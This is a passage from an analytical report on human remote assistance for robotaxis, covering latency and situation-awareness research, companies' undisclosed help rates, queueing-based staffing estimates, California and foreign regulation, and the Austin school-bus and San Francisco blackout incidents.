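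Results also conflict on whether variable delays are worse than stable ones. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work in which remote drivers coped better with small, stable delays than with highly variable ones. Neumeier and colleagues did not find that variable delays necessarily made driving worse.

The car itself can also be slow to respond. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports that a real test vehicle carried out steering commands with delays of up to 750 milliseconds, mostly because of its control system. The researchers considered their system safe only below 20 km/h. Tesla's cap of 10 mph (16 km/h) is below that limit, but the result may not apply to other vehicles.

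### What a remote person can see

Driving a car remotely is harder than driving it from on board, even without any delay. *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (2024) attributes the high workload to performing the whole driving task while physically disconnected from the vehicle. Linkov and Vanžura (2021), in *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, point out that drivers sense some things, such as the slope of the road and the car's speed, partly through their bodies. A remote driver's screen has to supply those cues in some other way.

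Advice depends less on bodily cues, but the agent still needs what researchers call situation awareness, which means noticing what is there, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) argue in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* that existing accounts of situation awareness, developed for people inside vehicles, do not fit remote operators. A driver on board has usually seen the last few minutes of road, while an agent joins partway through, which is presumably why Waymo lets agents rewind the video.

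In an exploratory experiment, *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), the same researchers showed ten people eight videos of motorways, rural roads, residential streets and main roads. When each video stopped, participants described aloud what was happening and what could happen next. Their descriptions show what people notice without prompting. The experiment cannot show how often an agent would answer a real request wrongly, because it had only ten participants and gave them no questions to answer.

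Picture quality probably matters more to an agent than latency does. She can wait half a second for a clear picture of the cones, but an earlier picture doesn't help if she can't make them out. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite a study in which Hoffmann and others compressed the video from a remotely operated vehicle. People reacted significantly more slowly at the heaviest compression levels, which the researchers judged unsuitable for safety reasons.

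The 3D picture can also mislead the remote agent, because it shows only what the software has detected. If the software misses a van because low sun has washed out the camera video, the 3D picture shows an empty lane, and an agent who trusts it over the video will confirm the mistake.

### Can the vehicle reject bad advice?

According to Markey's report, every company said its ADS would ignore dangerous advice. Markey doubts this because a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information.

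The veto protects well against paths that run into detected objects, but poorly against wrong answers about what is happening in a scene. In the cyclist example, the ADS could check the agent's path against a cyclist it had already detected. It has no such check when the agent answers a question that the ADS could not resolve. When the ADS requests help to determine whether a bus is still loading and the agent wrongly says no, it lacks the information it would need to reject the answer.

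Koopman goes further in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, suggesting that one could argue Waymo's cars revert to Level 2 for some tens of seconds while they request help, then return to Level 4. Waymo's account contradicts this, since its agents are not supposed to watch the road or prevent collisions, which a Level 2 driver must do. SAE also assigns levels by the roles intended in the design. But Koopman's point has some force when a safe manoeuvre depends on the agent's answer, because the agent is then doing part of the driving task, recognising what other road users are doing, without a driver's view or controls.

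The senator's office also argues that a car designed to pull over when it loses contact must rely on remote staff. This seems only partly right, because the design shows that the car may need them to complete a trip, while the companies' claim is about immediate safety. That claim would be false if the car needed help to find a safe place to stop. In their letters, the companies say it doesn't, but they give no test results.

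### What the companies withheld

All seven companies declined to disclose how often remote staff assist their vehicles. Waymo called the figure a trade secret that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. It added that the number of requests is "not material" to the performance of the automated driving system because the car resolves most of them itself. May Mobility objected that the rate changes quickly and that companies measure it differently, so comparisons could mislead. Nuro cited security, privacy and commercial confidentiality. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies.

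Markey argues that because companies promote their vehicles as autonomous and safer than human drivers, the public should know how much the vehicles depend on people. He considers Tesla's silence especially worrying because its operators can drive the cars remotely. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, suspects that companies withhold the figures because they would make clear "how not-capable these systems really are", as she told Wired, according to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*.

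The companies are right that a high rate of requests is not evidence of danger. A cautious car might send many unnecessary requests, and a car that sends none could be driving very well or failing to detect its own errors. But Markey also asked what proportion of sessions lead to human input that changes the vehicle's plan, which would exclude requests that resolve themselves. Waymo's objection to the raw count is a reason to publish that proportion, and the company withheld both figures. It said that requests per mile have fallen materially over time, but nobody outside the company can check this without the numbers.

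The rate also matters because more questions mean more wrong answers. Waymo provides over 400,000 paid trips a week. If its agents answered one driving question for every ten trips and got one answer in a thousand wrong, they would give 40 wrong answers a week. At one question per trip, they would give 400. These rates are invented, and most wrong answers would probably be harmless. Waymo scores its agents on correctness, Tesla audits a random sample of its help requests, and May Mobility searches a database for sessions that its staff could have handled better. The companies therefore have at least some of the data needed to estimate an error rate, but none of the letters includes one.

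Markey also asked for every crash or near miss to which remote assistance had contributed. Motional reported none, although Markey's office notes that Motional's vehicles typically operate with a human supervisor on board. Aurora repeated that its staff only give advice, but did not say whether the advice was ever wrong. May Mobility and Zoox pointed to their crash reports to NHTSA, which can include collisions that followed bad advice but would usually omit near misses. Waymo treated its answer as confidential, though it noted that it does not hide the descriptions in its crash reports. Tesla's letter omits this question and those on frequency, latency and internal policies.

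Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate and is working on legislation to regulate remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

### The audit of Waymo

In November 2025, Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its remote assistance programme. Waymo (2025) reports that the auditors reviewed training and working practices and spent several days observing operations at a site. They confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed an industry guide to remote assistance. The letter to Markey adds that the audit covered cybersecurity and examined whether the work counted as remote assistance or remote driving.

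This is useful evidence that the procedures exist and that staff follow them, at least during a visit. It also gives some independent support to Waymo's claim that its agents advise and do not drive. However, Waymo's announcement does not include the rate of requests, the distribution of waiting times or the share of wrong answers. An organisation can follow a sound procedure and still make too many mistakes, just as Uber's ban on phones in Tempe did not stop its safety drivers from using them.

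The guide comes from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme whose members include Aurora, and Aurora says it led the effort to write the definitions. This does not discredit the guide, since companies often know most about a new technology, but conforming to it means that Waymo meets a standard the industry set for itself.

### Errors that trigger no request

Even a perfect remote agent can help only if the vehicle contacts her. If the cameras miss a stopped van and the software classifies the lane as empty with high confidence, the automated driving system detects no ambiguity and keeps driving without requesting help.

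The car in the first worked example fails once per 10,000 miles and detects 90% of its failures. With flawless agents and nobody on board, it would still have one unhandled failure per 100,000 miles. Hiring better agents, training them longer or moving them closer could not bring the rate below that.

Waymo's practice of requesting help even when the ADS could confidently proceed might reduce the problem a little. A developer could make the car send a question at every emergency scene or unusual work zone, even when the software had high confidence in its interpretation. An agent would then catch some of the misinterpretations made with high confidence. The software would still have to recognise such a scene, so this would not help with an object it had failed to detect.

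Another remedy would be for people to watch vehicles that have not requested help. Waymo says its agents do not do this, and Tesla's operators monitor a queue of requests and cannot connect to cars at will. Zoox's letter, by contrast, says its remote team "monitors the robotaxis in our fleet" as well as responding to requests, but also that its staff, whom it calls tacticians, are not "in the loop" until a request arrives. The letter does not explain what they watch in the meantime, how many vehicles each person watches, or whether they can stop a car.

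If monitoring means checking a map of the fleet, staff could notice problems that last for some time, such as a car that has stood still for several minutes, one that keeps circling the same block, or several cars struggling at one flooded junction. In the last case, they might direct the rest of the fleet elsewhere.

When a car misses a van, a remote tactician has little time to help. At 90 km/h, the van is six seconds away when it first comes within camera range. The tactician would have to be watching the right car's video already, see the van through the same glare, realise that the car was not slowing, and send a command over a link that may take a third of a second. Watching for such errors all day would be much the same task that Mackworth's observers struggled with.

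## How many vehicles one remote operator can support

Remote assistance saves a company money only if one person can support many vehicles. The usual measure is vehicles per operator, the number of vehicles in service for each remote assistance operator on duty. Published figures range from two to more than 40, but they differ in which jobs, staff and vehicles they include.

Even a well-defined number of cars per operator means little without knowing how often each car asks for help, how long an operator spends on each request, how long a car can reasonably wait, and how many cars are on the road. An operator with 40 cars that each ask once a day has almost nothing to do. If each car asks every ten minutes, she gets a new request every 15 seconds on average and probably can't keep up.

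### What the published figures count

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any given time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), an analysis of a state bill by the California Senate Committee on Transportation, rounds this to 40.

Dividing the 3,000 cars by the 70 agents does not give a staffing ratio, because some of the cars are at a depot, charging or awaiting repair, and the agents include Waymo's specialised crash-response team. Excluding the parked cars would lower the number of cars per agent, and excluding the crash specialists would raise it.

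Waymo's mileage allows a rough estimate of how many of its cars are on the road. Four million miles a week is about 24,000 miles an hour, averaged over day and night. If a car in service averages 20 miles an hour, including stops (an assumption), about 1,200 cars are on the road at a typical moment, or 17 per agent. At 10 miles an hour, there are about 2,400 cars, or 34 per agent. Demand also varies through the day. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan staffing, so it presumably puts more agents on duty at busy times.

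The number of agents on duty also differs from the number employed. Staffing one desk 24 hours a day, seven days a week takes at least four full-time people, so keeping 70 agents on duty would take a workforce of roughly 300. Waymo could truthfully report either 43 cars per agent on duty or about ten per agent employed.

The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, had about 1.5 workers for every vehicle. Cruise told CNBC that it had used roughly one remote assistance agent for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Both figures could be true, because the newspaper's figure covered operations staff more broadly.

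Cruise also disclosed how much help its cars needed, which makes its ratio more informative than Waymo's. A car started a remote session every four or five miles, and Kyle Vogt, then chief executive, said the cars were in such sessions 2–4% of the time. If every session occupied an agent throughout, an agent supporting 15 to 20 cars would be busy for 30% to 80% of a shift. The true share was probably lower, since Vogt said the cars resolved many requests before a person looked at them. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, so these figures are historical.

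Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, told investors in 2025 that it was aiming for 30 vehicles per remote assistant by the end of that year. Like Waymo's figure, this target does not show how often the cars ask for help or how long they wait.

The number also depends on the operator's job. According to Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, some remote staff have steering wheels and either drive the car or watch it continuously as a safety driver would. Someone who must be ready to brake for one car can't do the same for 40 others, but someone who only answers questions might support all of them.

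### A queueing example

A remote assistance centre resembles a telephone call centre, and the same mathematics applies. The Erlang C formula, named after the Danish telephone engineer A. K. Erlang, gives the share of callers who have to wait when n operators are on duty. It depends on the load, a, which is the number of requests per second multiplied by the seconds each one takes:

Share who wait, C = W ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)! + W), where W = (aⁿ/n!) × n/(n − a)

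Mean wait = C × handling time ÷ (n − a)

In a hypothetical example, a company has 1,000 cars on the road. Each car sends one request an hour, and an operator needs 30 seconds to handle it. That creates 30,000 seconds of work an hour, enough to keep 8.3 operators constantly busy. The company puts 12 operators on duty, or one for every 83 cars. About 18% of requests have to wait, the mean wait over all requests is 1.4 seconds, and about one request in 220 waits more than 30 seconds.

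This looks like comfortable staffing, but a small change in handling time ruins it:

| Time per request | Operators' worth of work | Requests that wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 8.3 | 18% | 1.4 s |
| 40 s | 11.1 | 72% | 33 s |
| 45 s | 12.5 | Nearly all | Grows until demand falls |

All three centres in the table have 83 cars per operator, so the ratio alone can't distinguish them. Adding ten seconds to each request makes the mean wait more than 20 times as long, because operators lose the spare time they had for catching up. At 45 seconds per request, more work arrives than 12 operators can do.

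A larger fleet also increases the number of cars each operator can support, even if the cars don't improve. With 10,000 cars, requests would keep an average of 83.3 operators busy, and 94 operators would keep the share of requests that wait at about 18%. Each operator would then support 106 cars instead of 83. A large pool needs proportionally fewer spare operators because random peaks and lulls in requests partly cancel out.

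Erlang C assumes that every caller waits until someone answers. Waymo's ADS resolves most of its questions before an operator answers, so the formula would overstate waits at a centre like Waymo's if applied to every request. A more serious problem is that it also assumes requests arrive independently.

### When many cars ask at once

If 300 of the 1,000 cars request help at the same moment, the last one gets its answer after about 12.5 minutes, because the 12 operators can answer 12 cars every 30 seconds. A power cut that darkens the traffic lights, as in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, might cause such a surge.

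If the usual 17 requests a minute keep arriving while the operators complete 24 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only about seven a minute and takes roughly 41 minutes to clear. A dark junction may also be harder to assess than an odd pattern of cones. If each car took a minute instead of 30 seconds, the last of the 300 would wait 25 minutes for an answer, even without the usual requests.

If the same 300 requests were spread over 18 minutes, they would be a normal load, and most would not wait at all. Average staffing therefore does not indicate how well a centre copes with correlated demand. Two companies with the same request rates, handling times and mean waits in a normal week could still differ greatly in how many of their cars stop during a blackout.

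Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, model a remote centre as a queue in which requests can arrive in large batches. They calculate the probability that demand exceeds the centre's capacity and use it to choose the number of agents. A company using such a model would still need to know how large its batches can be, and its normal operating data may contain few examples of large ones.

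How long the cars can wait depends on where they stop. A car that has pulled into an empty parking space could wait 12 minutes without endangering anyone, though its passenger might get out. A car that has stopped in a junction blocks buses and ambulances from the first minute. The companies' assurance that a car stays safe if no operator answers covers the car and the people near it, but not the effect on a city when 300 cars stop and wait at once.

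The company would need 150 operators to answer all 300 within a minute. In an ordinary hour, those operators would be busy less than 6% of the time.

Companies have cheaper ways to prepare. Zoox said in its letter to Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, reduces the number of robotaxis available, activates more staff or transfers sessions to another centre. Taking cars out of service before a storm should help a great deal, but once 300 cars have stopped, withdrawing others only prevents the queue from growing.

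Waymo spreads its agents over four sites and automatically reassigns work if one fails. This helps only if the remaining sites have people to spare. If the company in the example splits its 12 operators evenly between two sites and loses one site, the remaining six have enough work for 8.3 people, and the backlog grows by 280 requests an hour. Waymo says in its letter that it can deploy additional agents when needed, but not how many or how quickly.

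### What experiments have measured

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can manage her fan-out. The simplest estimate needs two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work before it needs attention, and interaction time is how long the person then spends on it:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If each car runs for an hour between requests and then needs 30 seconds of help, one operator can support 121 cars, a fan-out of 121. This is an upper limit because it leaves the operator no idle time and assumes that no two cars ask for help at once and that the operator understands each new car's situation immediately.

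*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) dropped those assumptions for a person supervising several simulated drones. It added the time a drone waits while the operator reorients herself, while she deals with other drones, and while she has not noticed that it needs attention. Predicted capacity fell by up to 67%, mostly because of the last of these delays. Even when the drones were automated enough that the operator only handled exceptions, capacity fell by 36%.

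Drones differ from robotaxis, but switching between vehicles delays the operator in a similar way. An agent who has just answered a question about a lorry in Phoenix may next see a junction in San Francisco, at night, from a car that has already been waiting. Suppose she needs ten seconds to work out where the car is and what it is trying to do. In the queueing example, those ten seconds raise the mean wait from 1.4 seconds to 33. A planner who timed only the typing of answers would badly underestimate the staff required.

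Long queues may also lead to mistakes, because time pressure gives agents a reason to look less carefully. Waymo scores its agents on both correctness and speed, which can conflict at a busy centre, where answering each request a few seconds faster shortens everyone's wait. According to its letter, Waymo also decertifies an agent immediately after a mistake and requires remedial training, which should discourage rushing. It would be easy to test whether the pressure to be fast outweighs the pressure to be careful by giving agents the same recorded scenes with short and long queues and comparing their error rates.

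Experiments on road vehicles have not produced an agreed number. The California Senate Committee on Transportation found studies that recommended anything from two to 12 vehicles per remote assistant. It singles out an experiment, published in 2025, in which people monitored simulated automated vehicles. The researchers recommended five to seven vehicles per person. Nine seemed possible under some conditions, but they warned that performance might suffer during a surge.

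Monitoring vehicles, as the participants did, takes attention even when nothing happens, so the workload grows with the number of cars. Waymo's agents wait for questions, so their workload grows with the number of requests. The study therefore doesn't show that Waymo has only a sixth of the staff it needs.

The same distinction shows why watching several cars is a poor defence against unannounced failures. An operator who watches seven video feeds in turn, for two seconds each, returns to each feed every 14 seconds. If a stopped van becomes visible to one of the cars six seconds before impact, there is a 43% chance that she never looks at that car's feed in time to see it. The chance rises to 60% with ten feeds and 90% with 40. These figures assume that she does nothing else, never tires and recognises the van whenever it is on the feed she is watching. She also needs time to respond, so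 she would fail more often than this.

The recommended seven vehicles per person may therefore be too few for answering questions and far too many for preventing collisions. Future studies would be easier to use if they reported request rates, handling times and wrong answers alongside the recommended ratio, and if they tested participants with a sudden, unexpected rise in demand.

### Staffing rules in California

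California came close to setting the number by law. Senator Dave Cortese's bill, SB 1246, originally required at least one remote assistant or remote driver for every three autonomous passenger vehicles at all times. A later California Legislature analysis lists an amendment that changed this to one for every five.

*California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, from the free-market think tank Reason Foundation, objects that the one-to-three version of the rule treated remote drivers and remote assistants alike and ignored measures such as the number of requests. Both points seem right. In the queueing example, requiring one operator for every five cars would mean 200 operators with only enough work to keep 8.3 of them busy, so each would be busy 4% of the time. If better software halved the number of requests, the rule would still require 200 operators.

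But those 200 operators would answer all 300 cars within a minute after the power cut. A fixed ratio wastes staff on ordinary days in order to have capacity on a bad one. Cortese was concerned about bad days, since he wrote the bill in response to cars that had stalled in front of firefighters and police. A different rule might secure the same capacity for less money, for instance with trained staff who do other work until a surge begins.

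California's SB 1246 requires companies to maintain enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote assistance or remote driving sessions. It was signed on 30 September 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 July 2028. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists no ratio of vehicles to remote operators among the law's main provisions.

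That requirement addresses surges more directly than a ratio does, but its effect depends on how regulators interpret "maximum". It could mean the number of sessions needed during a citywide power cut, when most of the fleet might need help. If it means the most sessions a company has had, or the most its own software allows, a company could comply without preparing for anything worse. Communications capacity also might not include staff, and a network that can carry 300 video streams does not help much if only 12 operators are there to watch them.

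The March version of the bill required both remote drivers and remote assistants to be in the United States and to hold a California licence. According to Legal 500, the final law requires only remote drivers to be in the country and hold a licence valid in California. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the senator's office, also mentions only remote drivers. On that reading, Waymo could keep its assistants in the Philippines.

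Since July 2026, a remote human operator has had to answer California's dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds. Within two minutes of receiving an emergency message that marks off an area, companies must also direct their cars to leave or avoid it. These deadlines protect first responders, but neither limits how long a car may wait after it asks for help. SB 1246 adds local penalties of up to $10,000 per vehicle when a car blocks an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes.

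The new law also requires companies to record immobilised vehicles, obstructions and their technicians' response times, and to send the records to the state every quarter. The state will publish summaries for each company. These summaries could show for the first time which companies' cars get stuck most often, although they may not include how long a car waited for a remote answer.

### Rules elsewhere

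Trial guidelines issued by China's transport ministry in December 2023 let a fully automated taxi use a remote safety operator in a designated area if the city government agrees. They require at least one operator for every three vehicles. Pony.ai's target of 30 vehicles per assistant fits this rule only if its assistants do a different job from the guidelines' remote safety operators, or if local rules allow a different ratio. Chinese and American ratios are also hard to compare because they may count operators who do different jobs.

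Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving sets no fixed number of vehicles per remote supervisor. It requires a "technical supervisor" who can remotely deactivate a driverless vehicle and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. A 2022 ordinance required this supervisor to have a driving licence and a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree or certification as a technician. A separate regulation has allowed remote driving on a trial basis since December 2025.

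An engineering degree might help a supervisor understand why a vehicle has stopped. It seems less useful for judging whether a cyclist is about to pull out, and requiring one makes it expensive to keep spare supervisors on duty. The licence that California requires shows that someone knows the rules of the road, but not that she can interpret what the software displays.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a licence for companies that operate vehicles with no responsible user on board. The Act does not set a ratio of vehicles to remote operators. It leaves the companies' detailed duties to regulations, and the government plans to implement the full system in the second half of 2027. UN Regulation No. 157 is written for cars with a driver inside, so it gives no guidance on remote staffing.

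The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. On 31 March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) said he would soon introduce a bill on where remote operators work, the delay in their connection, their qualifications and what companies must report. He does not appear to have introduced it by December 2026. The statement did not mention a ratio of vehicles to operators or a maximum waiting time.

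Markey's AV Safety Data Act, a separate bill his office announced in January 2026, would make companies report miles travelled, unplanned stoppages and certain injuries. If it passed, anyone could divide stoppages by miles, which would be a better measure of how often cars get stuck than the number of operators. An August 2026 House bill on emergency responders would require a 24-hour hotline and minimum performance standards, but Holland & Knight's lawyers think Congress is unlikely to act on it this session.

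### Maturity or a thinner reserve

Companies can reasonably present more vehicles per operator as a sign of progress. Cars that request help less often need fewer operators, and Waymo reports that its requests per mile are falling. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. If the number of other interactions stayed the same, the total fell by almost 90%. But the same percentages would fit a fleet that now requests help far more often for other reasons, so they don't show how much the need for help has fallen.

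The ratio can also rise because of a larger pool of operators, shorter calls, longer waits or fewer spare staff. Only a drop in requests can reflect better driving software, but it may also mean that the car has stopped requesting help in scenes it still misinterprets. If the car in the first worked example requested help for only 45% of its failures instead of 90%, it would make half as many requests and be more dangerous.

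Genuine improvement still thins the reserve. Extending the invented example, suppose the cars become ten times better at resolving their own questions, and the company reduces its staff accordingly:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per car | One an hour | One every ten hours |
| Operators for 1,000 cars | 12 | 3 |
| Cars per operator | 83 | 333 |
| Mean wait on an ordinary day | 1.4 s | 0.8 s |
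| Last of 300 simultaneous requests answered after | 12.5 min | 50 min |

Service improves on every ordinary day, and the company would see nothing wrong in its records. But after a power cut, the last car to get help waits four times as long. Bainbridge's irony applies to the whole centre, because the automation that makes people unnecessary most of the time also means they are missing when many cars need help at once.

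How many cars one operator can support depends mainly on whether better software reduces simultaneous requests as much as ordinary ones. If the improved cars could also cross junctions with failed traffic lights unaided, perhaps only 30 would request help during the power cut, and three operators would answer the last request after five minutes. But engineers improve software mainly for the situations that cars encounter most often. A fleet could learn to handle cones, double-parked lorries and blocked pick-up areas, yet need as much help as before in a rare event that affects every car in the city.

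On-call operators could restore much of the reserve capacity. If 30 of them joined the three on duty after ten minutes, the group would clear all 300 requests in about 14 minutes in total, instead of 50. This would cost less than keeping 33 people on duty all day, but the on-call operators would need regular practice to stay effective.

A regulator could check such a plan with an unannounced drill that sends several hundred simulated requests to the centre without moving any cars. The drill would measure how long the last request waited and how many answers were wrong. Neither can be calculated from the number of vehicles per operator.

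## Remote assistance failures in robotaxi service

In documented robotaxi cases, remote agents have answered wrongly or too late. In others, the car never requested help, or its automatic response caused the harm before anyone could look.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, an undivided road with two lanes in each direction. The bus's red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms were out on the side nearest the oncoming lanes. It was daylight and the weather was clear. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

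Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the lane to the Waymo's right, and the agent answered "No". The Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but there was no crash.

Neither network delay nor overseas staffing, two common worries about remote assistance, explains this error. The car was stationary and not approaching a hazard, so a delay of a fraction of a second would have made no difference. The agent worked in the United States, where every state requires drivers to stop for a loading school bus.

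The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No". Its preliminary report does not describe the images the agent saw or how long the agent looked at them. The wording of the question may have contributed, because it joins two conditions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The agent may also have taken the four cars that had driven past as a sign that traffic was free to move.

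#### Why the car accepted the answer

The companies' check on dangerous advice works poorly when an agent answers a question that the ADS could not resolve. The preliminary report mentions no obstacle in the Waymo's lane, and the ADS had asked about the lights and stop arms that warned a child might step out.

The ADS had some evidence of active signals, since it had stopped. If it had put the chance of active signals at 80%, and agents get such questions wrong 1% of the time (both figures are invented), the chance that the signals are active after a "No" is still about 4%. That risk might be acceptable when deciding whether a cardboard box blocks the lane, but it is far too high when children are boarding a bus and the vehicle could wait a little longer.

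If a second agent independently gave the same answer, the chance would fall to about one in 2,450. In practice the gain would be smaller, because two people looking at the same images will make some of the same mistakes. Even so, a cautious design would keep the car waiting after a single "Yes" and release it only after more than one "No".

The NTSB has not determined a probable cause, so the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates its findings. The agent's answer was wrong, but the board could still find fault with the prompt, the images or the software's reliance on a single answer. The investigation began in January 2026 and could take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, so the final report may not appear until early 2027.

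#### Earlier buses and a different fault

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses since September 2025, and the company traced those cases to its software. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo says that a car waiting for a bus could calculate that it was holding up the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way. The fault appeared after a software release in August 2025 changed how the automated driving system predicted other road users' behaviour. Waymo knew of 12 citations and had installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November.

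A worse case than the one in January occurred in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, when a Waymo stopped for a school bus, then drove around its front and down its left side. It passed close to students getting off, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

The two faults have different causes, though on video both show a car stopping for a bus and then leaving too soon. Waymo's recall report describes a mistake in the software's reasoning and mentions no remote agent, whereas the January mistake came from a remote agent. Correcting the software's reasoning about blocked buses does not prevent an agent from giving a wrong answer.

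Violations continued after the fix. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* reported that Austin's school bus cameras had recorded at least 22 violations, with children visible in seven of the videos. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA also aims to establish what caused the later incidents, which may show how many involved a remote agent.

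Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation can lead to a citation only if someone records it. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on bystanders.

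### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a surge in confirmation requests created a backlog and delayed the answers.

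The cars handled the blackout well at first. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo product director Chinmay Jain told a city hearing in March 2026 that requests overloaded the system as the blackout continued into the evening, and that some cars waited at junctions.

Waymo told the state regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the outage area between noon and 11 pm, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). By Waymo's count, they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times, and 96% of those stops ended when the car drove on. That is nearly two long stops per car, and at least 53 hours of standing still in total. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which seems to confuse stops with cars. It also reports that someone had to retrieve a car manually at least 63 times.

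Some of these stops may have been due more to gridlock than to unanswered requests for remote assistance. Waymo has claimed confidentiality for the detailed data, so the city cannot sort the stops by cause or see how long they lasted.

The consequences for emergency services are better documented. The times below come from the city's filing, except for the mayor's text message, which Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) quotes:

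| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| 5:14 pm | Dispatchers send an ambulance, which a disabled Waymo stops on the way |
| 5:28 pm | City staff first call Waymo's hotline about the ambulance |
| 5:32 pm | Dispatchers send firefighters to another fire and tell robotaxi companies to avoid the area |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call Waymo because one of its cars is blocking Grant Avenue near that fire |
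| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about the same fire |
| 5:53 pm | A dispatcher is still on hold with Waymo about Grant Avenue |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service; city staff call again about the ambulance |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about robotaxis |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Waymos also blocked public transit vehicles in seven reported incidents, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. Waymo told the regulator its cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Fire department records identify only three. But SFMTA says its counts are probably low because city staff put their work before record-keeping. It also says the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the outage.

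#### Two overloaded services

The blackout overloaded both Waymo's remote assistance and its telephone hotline for first responders. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold, with one call lasting 53 minutes. Both services failed for the same reason, because each car that waited too long for remote assistance could block someone who then had to call the hotline. There had been an earlier warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response and the mayor had to text the company.

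Before Waymo published its account, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars might have lost their wireless connection, that they might have rejected the agents' recommendations, or that Waymo might have been managing its queue of requests badly. Waymo's account fits the last explanation, but it also fits a shortage of agents. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. In such a jam, a car could get a prompt response from an agent and still be unable to move, because the car in front was waiting for its own response.

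Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stall looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The distinction is not clear-cut, because the software triggered the confirmation requests and the company decided how many people would be available to answer them. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment. Even if a check makes a car safer at a dark junction, hundreds of cars needing one at once can make a city less safe.

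The earlier examples treated R, the chance that the human fails after a request, as a fixed number. At a remote centre, R depends on how many other cars are waiting. The agents may have judged every junction correctly that evening, but a correct answer that came 20 minutes late was of little use to a car blocking an ambulance.

#### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main remedy was a software update that gives its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Reducing requests is probably more effective than hiring more staff, because it works however many cars are on the road. But it removes some human checks, so it is safe only if the cars handle dark junctions well without them. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they do, although Waymo does not say how many of those a human confirmed.

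At the March hearing, Waymo also described more training for its hotline staff and a system for dealing with the most important problems first. It declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic, its ratio of remote operators to vehicles, or when it would have more capacity.

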